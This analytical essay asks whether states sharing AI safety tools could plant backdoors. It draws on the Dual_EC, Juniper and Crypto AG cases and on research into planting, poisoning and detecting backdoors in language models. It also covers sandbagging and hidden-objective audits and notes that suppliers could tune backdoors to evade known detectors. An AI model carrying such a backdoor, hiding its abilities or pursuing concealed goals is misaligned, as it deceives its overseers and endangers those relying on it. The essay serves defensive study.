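Outsiders cannot determine through study whether anyone holds d. They can prove that d exists, but to calculate it they would have to reverse the multiplication, and this kind of encryption is safe because that is so hard to do. The designer could have removed the doubt by deriving Q from a public formula that left no room for choice, but the standard contained no such derivation. It explained how users could generate their own constants, but products that needed government certification had to use the published ones.

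People involved in the standard had noticed the problem. NIST later released emails from October 2004 in which John Kelsey, one of its cryptographers, asked a colleague on the standards project where Q came from. The colleague replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating it more openly. In January 2005, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom filed a patent application describing the trapdoor and ways to avoid it.

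### From a conference talk to withdrawal

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, publicly warned of the problem in a short talk at the annual Crypto conference. They showed how anyone who held d could recover the generator's secret from about 32 bytes of output, and tested the attack with their own constants. They were careful not to accuse NIST or the NSA of planting a backdoor, and said they did not know whether the designer had been aware of the problem. That November, the security writer Bruce Schneier told Wired readers not to use the generator under any circumstances.

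The warning had little official effect for six years. NIST kept Dual_EC in its standard. RSA Security, a large American seller of encryption software, had made it the default generator in its BSAFE toolkit in 2004, before NIST approved it, and kept it as the default. Many cryptographers assumed that nobody would choose such a slow and suspect generator, so it attracted little further research.

In September 2013 the New York Times, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. According to the newspaper, the NSA had written the generator's standard and pushed it through the international standards process. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator and reopened the standard for comment, while insisting that it would never deliberately weaken a cryptographic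 standard. RSA then told its customers to switch to another generator.

That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default in BSAFE. RSA denied ever entering a contract with the intention of weakening its products. The payment does not prove there was a backdoor, but it is hard to see why the NSA would pay to spread the slowest generator on the list unless it gained something from its use.

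NIST dropped Dual_EC from a draft of the revised standard in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015. A panel of outside experts that reviewed NIST's conduct found that it had relied too heavily on the NSA and urged it to build enough expertise to be able to reject the NSA's advice. One member, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, thought it highly likely that the NSA had designed Dual_EC to leak users' keys to itself alone.

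The NSA's fullest public comment came in early 2015 from Michael Wertheimer, its director of research, in a letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Wertheimer called the agency's failure to drop its support after the 2007 talk "regrettable" and accepted that its advocacy of the generator cast suspicion on its other work on standards, but he did not say the agency had known d. He described the affair as a mistake about when to stop supporting a doubtful algorithm, which is much less than the leaked memos are said to show. The owner of a well-hidden weakness can give this sort of answer, and the people who rigged Crypto AG's cipher machines also wanted any weakness that was discovered to pass for an error.

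### The stolen backdoor at Juniper

The trapdoor in Dual_EC looks safe to its designer because only the holder of d can use it. In December 2015 the American network company Juniper announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that ran its NetScreen firewalls. Businesses and governments used these firewalls for virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections that carry an organisation's traffic across the internet. One piece of the code let an intruder log in remotely. The other let someone who had only recorded the encrypted traffic decrypt it.

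Outside researchers reverse-engineered the software within days, and Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained their findings in *On Juniper backdoor* (2015). NetScreen devices had for years contained a generator based on Dual_EC. In 2012 someone changed the code again and broke the encryption by replacing only a few constants. The intruder put in a new Q, presumably one with a known d, and so could exploit the existing weakness without discovering the original secret.

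Juniper had publicly acknowledged in 2013 that it used Dual_EC, but said this was harmless because it had chosen its own Q and passed the output through a second generator, which would hide it from an eavesdropper. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, found that a programming error made the software skip the second generator and use Dual_EC's raw output directly. The software also sent enough of that output unencrypted in the VPN's opening exchange for an eavesdropper to recover the generator's secret. To confirm this, the researchers installed a Q whose d they knew and decrypted a VPN connection from recorded traffic.

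The error, the longer stretch of visible output and Dual_EC all arrived in the same version of ScreenOS in 2008. Checkoway and colleagues had the complete program and great expertise, but they could not tell from the code whether a careless engineer or a saboteur was responsible for the combination. Juniper has not explained how it generated its original Q. Its emergency repair in December 2015 restored that constant, and the company removed Dual_EC only later.

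Juniper's customers included American government agencies, so a weakness of American design had probably exposed American secrets. When Justin Bronk warned that an adversary could exploit an F-35 kill switch, he assumed that the adversary would first have to discover it. The intruder at Juniper only had to get into the company's software and change a number. Similarly, if a supplier of safety tools leaves a replaceable constant or key in a lock on a rival's missiles, a third state that reaches the software could gain control of the lock. A supplier that shared the lock to prevent an accidental war should fear this even if it expects nobody to blame it for the backdoor.

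### The years between suspicion, attribution and proof

The table shows when each grade of discovery became public. The Dual_EC timeline starts with the NIST standard, although some products already used the generator by then.

| Weakness | In place from | Public suspicion | Public attribution | Proof that others can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants in Dual_EC | June 2006 | August 2007 | September 2013, to the NSA, in press reports of leaked memos | None that anyone holds d |
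| Juniper's replaced constant | 2012 | December 2015 | 2021, to hackers linked to China, in a Bloomberg report | Of the tampering, December 2015; of the culprit, none |

Suspicion that Dual_EC had a backdoor took 14 months to emerge, and attributing it to the NSA took another six years. Those six years matter most for deterrence, because the standard stayed in force, RSA kept Dual_EC as its default, and the NSA faced almost no visible consequences. The trade and diplomatic losses that followed Snowden's leaks came only after 2013. An official who approved the generator in 2006 and expected to spend four years in the job would have left long before those losses.

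In the Juniper case, nobody outside the company seems to have suspected the replaced constant for three years. Once Juniper looked, it could compare the code with its own records and show that someone had altered it, even before anyone could say who was responsible. The recipient of a shared tool usually has no such records because the supplier wrote the original, so a constant planted in the first version would look like part of the design.

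Mathematics did very little to close the gap in either case. Shumow and Ferguson took the analysis of Dual_EC about as far as it could go, but only an insider's documents could show that the weakness was deliberate. The gap might well be longer for a state with fewer contractors, or with staff less likely to leak. It could be shorter if the victim has spies in the supplier's agencies, although a government with a good spy has reason to keep the discovery quiet and feed false information through the backdoor.

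The Dual_EC dates put h, the yearly chance of discovery, at roughly 14%, or one attribution in a little over seven years. With the invented exposure cost of $10 billion, fear of exposure would deter only backdoors worth less than $1.4 billion a year. The 14% estimate is probably too high for backdoors in general, since it comes from a single case that might never have been attributed without Snowden's leak.

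Dual_EC was also unusually exposed to scrutiny, because anyone could download the standard and academics build reputations by finding such flaws. A tool that one state gives another in confidence may have only a few dozen qualified readers, all working for the recipient. They would be more motivated than the average academic, and the silo scheme shows that one suspicious reader can be enough. But Simmons had a fairly small design to examine, and the flaw in Dual_EC lay in two published numbers. Trained AI models contain billions of numbers that no designer chose individually, so a searcher has no comparable short list of places to look.

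## Whether a backdoor in an AI safety tool would be found

A state that wanted to make a rival's drones safer might offer a model that monitors a drone swarm's controller and flags orders outside the mission, a suite of tests for targeting models, or a dataset for training models to behave safely. Any of these could contain a backdoor. The monitoring model might fail to flag a forbidden order whenever a certain pattern, called a trigger, appears in its input. The test suite might skip the one condition in which the recipient's model fails. The dataset might contain a few examples that train the recipient's model to behave unsafely.

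The test suite is the easiest to check, because it consists mostly of ordinary code and written questions. A competent recipient can list what the tests cover and add what is missing. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors in new versions of a program by comparing their behaviour with a collection of examples of normal behaviour. When the researchers slipped 100 backdoor-triggering inputs into that collection, Lily's detection rate almost halved, to 54% for single code changes and 46% for full releases. A hardened mode that removes such inputs restored the original rate. A supplier that provides both a program and the examples of its normal behaviour could do the same, so the recipient should also use its own test inputs.

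### Why having the weights is not like having the source code

If a programmer hides a backdoor in source code, some part of the program has to specify the trigger and what it sets off. That part may be obscure, but an inspector who finds it can work out what it does. A model's weights have no such part. Training adjusts billions of numbers together until the outputs look right, and each number affects the answers to many unrelated inputs. Usually nobody, including the supplier, can explain what a given number does.

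Microsoft (2026), which introduces a scanner for backdoored language models, distinguishes two risks. Someone can tamper with the code that loads and runs a model, and ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against this. Someone can also train a hidden conditional rule into the weights, in which case the model behaves normally under almost all conditions.

The recipient can run the model as often as it likes, but each run shows only what the model does with one input. Ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ different prompts, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger is very unlikely to find it by chance. Planting a backdoor can take little effort. Microsoft researchers have shown that small changes to a model, with no retraining, can make an AI agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appears, as Pogorelec reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden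 backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

### What "undetectable" means in the 2022 theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical examination. The theorem concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "order within the mission" and "order outside it". A backdoor is undetectable if no examiner with realistic computing power, given the model, can do noticeably better than a coin toss at telling whether its maker trained it honestly or backdoored it. "Realistic" means that the running time of the examiner's method grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The backdoor's owner, who holds a secret key, can change the model's answer to any input by altering that input very slightly.

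The range of models the theorem covers depends on the examiner's access. If the examiner has only black-box access, meaning it can submit inputs and read the answers but not see the model, a supplier can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. A recipient that sends its data to a laboratory run by the supplier has only this kind of access. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

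The theorem covers far fewer models when the examiner has white-box access, which means seeing every weight and the training data. It applies to two kinds of small network, each with a single layer of randomly chosen features between input and output. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as does much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The proof for the other assumes that nobody can efficiently find a faint pattern hidden in a large mass of random data. Cryptographers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either.

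In the white-box case, the supplier tampers only with the random numbers used in training. It could run the agreed program on the agreed data, prove that it had done so, and still deliver a backdoored model unless the recipient controlled the randomness. The weakness in Dual_EC also lay in numbers that were supposed to be arbitrary. Goldwasser and colleagues regard the white-box result as a proof of concept because practical networks usually go through much more training after a random start. They left open whether such a backdoor would survive that training.

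Later work has extended undetectable backdoors to more kinds of models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) does this for language models through obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can follow how it works. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe this approach as far from practical and point out that even the honest models must contain scrambled parts. A recipient could refuse such a model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to already-trained image classifiers with many layers.

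Bogdanov and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, in which the backdoored and honest models are so alike statistically that even an examiner with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The result covers deep networks that meet several constraints, including a fixed random first layer. The owner of the backdoor can take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as nearly the same, so a forbidden order might pass for a routine one. Every honest model of this type also contains such pairs, although nobody can find them efficiently. Finding a pair would therefore not prove tampering, just as the secret multiplier in Dual_EC exists whether or not anyone holds it.

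These theorems refute the general claim that a good enough inspector will always find a backdoor, so that claim cannot justify a supplier's fear of inspection. They do not show that anyone can build a practical, undetectable backdoor into a large language model.

A supplier that shares only training data has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If an attacker can install such a backdoor, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that triggers it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the rules that were too hard for the defender to learn were also too hard for the attacker to install. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a dormant backdoor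 provides none until the crisis.

### Cleaning a model without finding anything

A recipient may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u and then add the results. The u cancels, so the answer should be x + y. In arithmetic that keeps only remainders, x + u and y − u each look completely random, so an attacker who had corrupted the answer for one particular x and y would gain nothing. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes errors very rare.

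The 2024 paper extends the method to models for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical forms, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The defender must assume that the correct answers nearly follow such a form, but the method works however the model's maker has tampered with it. Whether an order falls within a drone swarm's mission probably follows no such form, so the guarantee does not yet cover the tools that states would want to share.

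Rougher methods have a mixed record. The 2022 paper showed that adding random noise to every input can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters an input. It also proved that a supplier can rebuild any network so that standard further training leaves it unchanged. According to Microsoft, Anthropic found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors planted in language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that specialised training has since done better without knowledge of the trigger. The removal method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) works only after someone has identified the trigger.

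Cleaning can deter a supplier by lowering b, the yearly value of the backdoor. Unlike detection, it does not raise h, the yearly chance of discovery, because nobody learns that the backdoor was there. In the earlier example, the backdoor was worth planting because its value was $400 million a year and the expected loss from discovery was only $200 million a year. If the recipient's routine cleaning has a 60% chance of disabling the backdoor, its expected value drops to $160 million a year, which is less than the expected loss.

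### How often detectors succeed in experiments

Microsoft's scanner relies on three patterns that its researchers saw in models they had backdoored. Such a model tends to leak the training examples that planted the backdoor, the trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and incomplete versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor too. The scanner extracts leaked text, isolates suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers.

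*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner found 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. AI News puts the total at 47 backdoored models, including six with the more variable behaviour of inserting security holes into code when triggered. The scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of those six. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. If a supplier alters the weights directly, there may also be no poisoned training examples for the model to leak to the scanner.

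A different test examines how extra training has changed a model's weights and compares this with the changes in clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the test flagged every backdoored model, including those whose makers had camouflaged the change. It also flagged two of six clean models, apparently because the experimenters had trained them at a different speed. After they corrected for training speed, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in a batch of 50 suspects. A foreign supplier's training methods will differ from the recipient's in many ways, and these differences alone might make a clean model look suspicious. The recipient also needs clean models for comparison, which it may not have if the supplier built the whole model in secret.

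In an audit, people or AI agents try to find a hidden behaviour by whatever means they choose. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and had four teams investigate the model. Three teams uncovered the goal, but the fourth, which could neither see the weights nor search the training data, did not. No team examined a clean model, so the exercise did not measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

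In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues did mix honest and doctored models. One team produced five models, some of which deliberately hid their abilities, and an opposing team could not reliably tell which. That result is the more worrying one for a recipient, because a recipient does not know in advance whether there is a backdoor to find.

AuditBench is a larger collection of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built an AI investigator to examine the models and found that its success varied greatly with the method used to train in the behaviour. Models also trained to withstand questioning were harder to expose. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models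 in its trial. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed the hidden behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and far more often than an ordinary model, whereas a supplier could plant a behaviour that appears much less often.

Other researchers use probes, which are simple formulas that read a model's internal activity while it runs and estimate whether it is about to misbehave. On models with planted triggers, probes have scored above 99% on AUROC, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. This means that, given a random misbehaving case and a random normal one, the probe ranks the misbehaving one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered from normal prompts almost perfectly in models that switch from English to French or German when triggered.

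A probe can miss a backdoor if it tests for the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor that makes it switch from English to French when it reads a particular Latin phrase. Probes that identify the language being processed still classified the triggered text as English through most of the model's middle and later layers.

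*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a run-time check that works without guessing the trigger. A small second model predicts what the main model will write, and a burst of wrong predictions suggests that a backdoor has fired. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked normal. The check weakens if the second model has learned the same backdoor, which is a risk for a recipient that takes both models from one supplier. It would also raise the alarm only after the supplier had used the trigger, and a kill switch might not be used until the first hour of a war.

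Some methods would give the recipient reason to suspect a backdoor but no proof to show a third country. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases similar to the tag first, which would tell an auditor where to look, but none of those phrases set off the backdoor.

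All these rates probably overstate a state's risk of being caught. The experimenters mostly planted standard backdoors, whereas an intelligence agency can run every published detector on its own model and deliver only a version that passes. The state's remaining risk comes from detectors that the recipient keeps secret or that nobody has invented yet.

### Poisoned documents and inherited traits

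The recipient of a dataset can read it, but there may be a great deal to read. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger made the models write gibberish. The largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but about the same number of poisoned documents was enough for both.

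Suppose a shared dataset of a million documents contains 250 poisoned ones. An inspector who reads 1,000 at random has a 22% chance of encountering at least one poisoned document, and needs to read about 12,000 for a 95% chance. The inspector must then recognise the document as poisoned, which is easy if it ends in gibberish and much harder if it teaches a subtle preference. Automated searches can cover the whole dataset, but the people designing them also have difficulty knowing what to look for.

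Because the number is so small, a state caught supplying a backdoored model could also plausibly blame a third party, and the recipient might be unable to show otherwise. Language models learn from text collected across the internet, where anyone can publish 250 documents.

In some cases an inspector could read every line of a poisoned dataset and find only numbers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a second model on them. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Bad behaviour passed between models in the same way.

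The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same or a closely matched base model. A recipient that trains its own, different base model on the data would therefore probably avoid it. A recipient that also gets its base model from the supplier would still be exposed. A state weak enough to need help with safety data may well need the supplier's base model too.

### AI as an inspector of code and ciphers

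While model weights remain hard to read, AI has made code much easier to search. Anthropic launched a programme to find software flaws with its Mythos model, and six weeks later, in May 2026, the company said that researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects (Cimpanu, *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, 2026). A backdoor in code often looks like an ordinary vulnerability, so a search for vulnerabilities will sometimes find a backdoor.

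How many flaws AI finds depends on the software. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that the AI model Mythos had found one flaw in it. Curl has had decades of public scrutiny, so there may have been little left to find. A secret tool for a rival's missiles would have had far less scrutiny, but AI may also be worse at examining it. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, language models perform best on software similar to their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and less well on specialised code such as industrial control systems.

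AI has also begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack by Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years over two rounds. The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

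Mythos Preview also sped up the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the world's most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was simpler to confirm because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key (Cryptography Engineering blog, 2026). If a recipient found a backdoor that could be tested this way, it could prove to other states that the backdoor existed by giving them a program to run.

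These weaknesses were unintentional, but a planted one would have to escape the same search. In a benchmark of 191 tasks that university researchers and Anthropic released in July, five AI models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier ciphers, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic expects language models to uncover important weaknesses in less studied ciphers. An agency that rigged an obscure cipher twenty years ago, assuming few people would ever study it, now has to consider that a model might find the flaw.

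Direct tests on planted backdoors are less impressive, at least for compiled programs, where the recipient has no source code. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to well-known server programs and gave AI agents the tools that human analysts use. A skilled analyst could have spotted these backdoors fairly easily. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 49% of the tasks, and across all the models, 28% of the checks on clean programs ended in a false alarm. In one case Opus found the function containing the backdoor and saw that it ran commands, but concluded that this was normal for the program without checking whether the commands came from outside.

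Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's results page, shows that AI models are quickly getting better at this task. The best score rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, and newer models probably do better. One of OpenAI's models found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% but raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs.

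A detector of the second sort provides only weak evidence. Suppose the recipient initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a tool contains a backdoor. If the detector raises an alarm, that probability rises only to 24%, because most alarms would come from clean tools, and if it raises no alarm, the probability falls only to about 6%.

There is still no clear public case of AI exposing a backdoor that a state had planted in a product it supplied. The closest example is a trial at VirusTotal, a Google service that checks suspicious files. Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025), in *Reversing at Scale*, ran an AI system on 9,981 new programs for Apple devices in a single day. It found several pieces of malware that no antivirus product had flagged, and identified 30 harmless files that antivirus products had wrongly flagged. But malware built to steal passwords is easier to recognise than a backdoor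 that looks like a mistake.

### Today's tool and tomorrow's detector

h is probably highest for readable source code. An inspector can cover all of it, AI is making the search cheaper every month, and anyone can check a suspicious passage once somebody has pointed it out. Compiled code is harder, but recent progress suggests that the gap is closing.

Devices take longer to check because somebody has to open them. Antipov (2026), in *Аппаратные бэкдоры — ВСЁ* ("Hardware backdoors are finished"), reported on VeriChat, an AI tool said to reveal hardware backdoors in seconds. If such a tool works from the chip's design, the recipient still has to confirm that the factory built the chip as designed, and faster software does little to speed that up.

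A constant h is a poor description for weights. A careful supplier has tested the model against known detection methods, so the chance of discovery may be close to zero at delivery and stay there until someone invents a better detector, when it jumps. The recipient can keep a copy of the weights indefinitely and run each new detector on it, even after it stops using the tool. The supplier cannot recall that copy or conceal the backdoor in it better.

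This changes the earlier calculation, which assumed that the risk of exposure ended when the backdoor stopped being useful. Suppose the recipient uses a tool for five years, the backdoor is worth $300 million a year, and h, the yearly chance of discovery, stays at 2%. Ignoring discounting, the supplier expects to gain about $1.44 billion and lose $0.96 billion (a 9.6% chance of a $10 billion exposure cost), so the backdoor pays. Now suppose the recipient keeps the tool for ten years after it stops using it, and better detectors raise h to 20% in those years. The total chance of discovery rises to about 90% and the expected loss to $9 billion, while the expected gain stays the same.

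Exposure of an old backdoor may do less damage, since governments change and the spying is over. But the supplier in this example would still be better off without the backdoor unless late exposure cost it less than about $600 million, or 6% of the original figure.

A supplier might avoid discovery by using one of the undetectable backdoors, if it could build one into a practical model. Backdoors that depend on hard lattice problems would be exposed if someone learned to solve those problems. The attack on HAWK is not a step toward that, because it exploits a feature found only in HAWK. No advance in computing would expose the backdoors that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, so only spies, defectors or leaked documents could reveal them.

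The discount rate dropped out when h was constant, but it matters again here because the gains come early and most of the risk comes late. A government that plans decades ahead has good reason to leave the weights alone, much more than an official who expects to move on within a few years.

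## Crypto AG: rigged cipher machines that sold despite repeated suspicion

From 1970 to 2018 the CIA secretly owned first half and later all of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to other governments. Customers found flaws in the machines, and journalists accused the company of working for Western intelligence, yet many governments kept buying. The case is the strongest known counterexample to the claim that fear of discovery deters suppliers from rigging their products.

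Most of the evidence comes from a 96-page history that the CIA completed in 2004 and from the later recollections of German intelligence officers. Greg Miller of the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained both. Miller described them in a February 2020 investigation, which the Daily Herald also ran as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. The people who ran the operation were proud of it and may exaggerate their cleverness. But the Germans wrote partly to correct the American version, and Dover and Aldrich's *Cryptography and the Global South* finds the main facts more credible because the two sides agree on them.

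### From an understanding to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made a fortune in the Second World War from a portable cipher machine for the US Army. In the early 1950s he designed a better one, which American codebreakers could not break at first. In 1951 he reached an understanding with William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist and an old friend. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved and older, weaker ones to everyone else, and the United States would compensate him for lost sales. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the officials who had to approve the deal rejected it in 1950 and again in 1951 because they did not trust Hagelin, but he acted as if they had accepted it.

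This arrangement kept good machines away from certain countries, but it did not put a backdoor in any machine. American officials had considered asking Hagelin to rig the machines, but Friedman had stopped them because he thought it would be asking too much of Hagelin. The opportunity to rig them came in the mid-1960s, when the company had to move from gears to electronics and lacked the skills to do so alone.

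An electronic cipher machine of that time produced a long stream of random-looking bits and added it to the message. The stream came from shift registers, which are rows of bits that all move one place at each step. The bit at the end drops out as output, and the machine fills the gap at the other end with a sum of certain bits in the row. A 16-bit register can go through at most 65,535 states before it starts again, so designers combine several registers to postpone the repeat. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a skilled designer could also build a machine whose output looked endlessly random but repeated soon enough for the NSA to exploit.

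Repetition is dangerous because it lets an eavesdropper remove the stream. If the machine adds the same stretch of stream, k, to two pieces of text, m₁ and m₂, anyone who intercepts both results can subtract one from the other:

**(m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂.**

If two messages are encrypted with the same keystream, subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the keystream and leaves only the difference between the original texts. Ordinary language is so predictable that codebreakers can often recover both texts from that difference. The NSA designed the inner workings of Crypto AG's first electronic machine, the H-460, and from then on the company made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged versions for the rest.

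By the end of the 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80 and ready to sell. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company in equal shares for about $5.75 million. Crypto Museum gives the price as 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million, but at the 1970 exchange rate that was about $5.8 million, so the two accounts probably describe the same payment. Annual sales more than tripled in the next five years. Over its lifetime the company sold to more than 120 countries, though never to the Soviet Union or China.

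### What the owners gained

According to Crypto Museum, the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted in 1977. The leaked papers put the share without Crypto AG at 29% or less. The backdoor therefore provided about half of the enciphered messages the NSA could read, and this gain is b in the earlier model.

The rigged machines exposed most of some countries' traffic. Crypto Museum reports that the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988, which was 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic. The Daily Herald gives the same figure for the entire Iran-Iraq war, and adds that the readable share would probably have fallen below 10% without the rigged machines. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, recalled that the agency could answer about 85% of President Carter's questions about how Tehran was reacting to American messages.

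The backdoor also harmed the owners in a way they did not see. Most of the machines used a weakened algorithm rather than a secret key that only the owners held, so any state with good codebreakers and fast computers could exploit it. Dover and Aldrich report that the Soviet Union did. During the Lebanon crisis in the 1980s, Soviet intelligence got its best information from cables the Greek ambassador sent home on a Crypto AG machine. Greece was a NATO ally, and the Americans had insisted on selling it readable equipment. As late as 2005, the CIA did not know how much Moscow had been able to read.

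### How the owners made discovery less likely and less harmful

A Liechtenstein law firm hid the purchase behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper and don't have to be registered in anyone's name. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. The partners also planned for Siemens, the German electronics company that advised on Crypto AG's products, to claim falsely that it owned Crypto AG if anyone asked.

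The German history records the principles for rigged algorithms that the partners agreed on around 1980. A weakness had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests", such as a check that zeros and ones appear equally often and in no obvious pattern. If someone found it anyway, it had to be "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

The first rule made customers less likely to become suspicious, and the second made suspicious customers less likely to identify the culprit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some customer finds a flaw in 30% of years and that customers accept the excuse nine times out of ten. The chance that a flaw leads to anything worse is then 3% a year. The excuse also gave the company a reason to install a replacement, which it could rig again.

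Crypto AG's own engineers were the most likely to notice weaknesses in its machines, and they found several. Peter Frutiger, who headed research, fixed Syria's machines so well that the NSA could no longer read Syrian traffic, and the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired him in 1977. The NSA and the CIA were furious with Wagner because they thought a resentful former employee was more dangerous than a suspicious current one. Wagner then hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not break it. The company made 50 machines with the algorithm before managers intervened, and sold them to banks. In 1979, another engineer, Jürg Spörndli, found that anyone who knew just 100 characters of an original message could break the HC-500 series, the company's main product.

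These engineers knew that outsiders had supplied the weak ciphers, but not who the outsiders were. When Wagner admitted to some of them that Crypto AG "was not entirely free to do what it wanted", they took him to mean that the German government had imposed limits on the technology. To restore order, the partners recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whose reputation nobody in the company could challenge. Widman met the NSA and its German counterpart every six weeks, agreed on new weaknesses with them, and handed the designs to the engineers.

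### Complaints, leaks and an arrest

Customers began to find flaws within a few years of the purchase. By 1976 Italy and Egypt had both found the weakness in the H-460 and wanted an explanation. Wagner charmed them and fitted a new algorithm, but the NSA could still read the messages with more computing power. Egypt complained about a different machine in 1978. Spörndli wrote a repair that would have shut the NSA out completely, but after an internal fight the company sent Egypt the NSA's version. That November, officials in Belgrade showed two visiting employees a working method for breaking a third machine. This time the company's engineers supplied their own repair before the NSA could offer one.

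The Argentine navy independently found Spörndli's flaw in June 1979 and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. The NSA had already prepared a new algorithm, and the Argentines accepted it. According to Crypto Museum, they really wanted to use the flaw against their neighbours and have the company promise not to tell anyone else about it. A recipient that finds a backdoor may therefore keep quiet for its own reasons, sparing the supplier most of the damage that exposure would cause.

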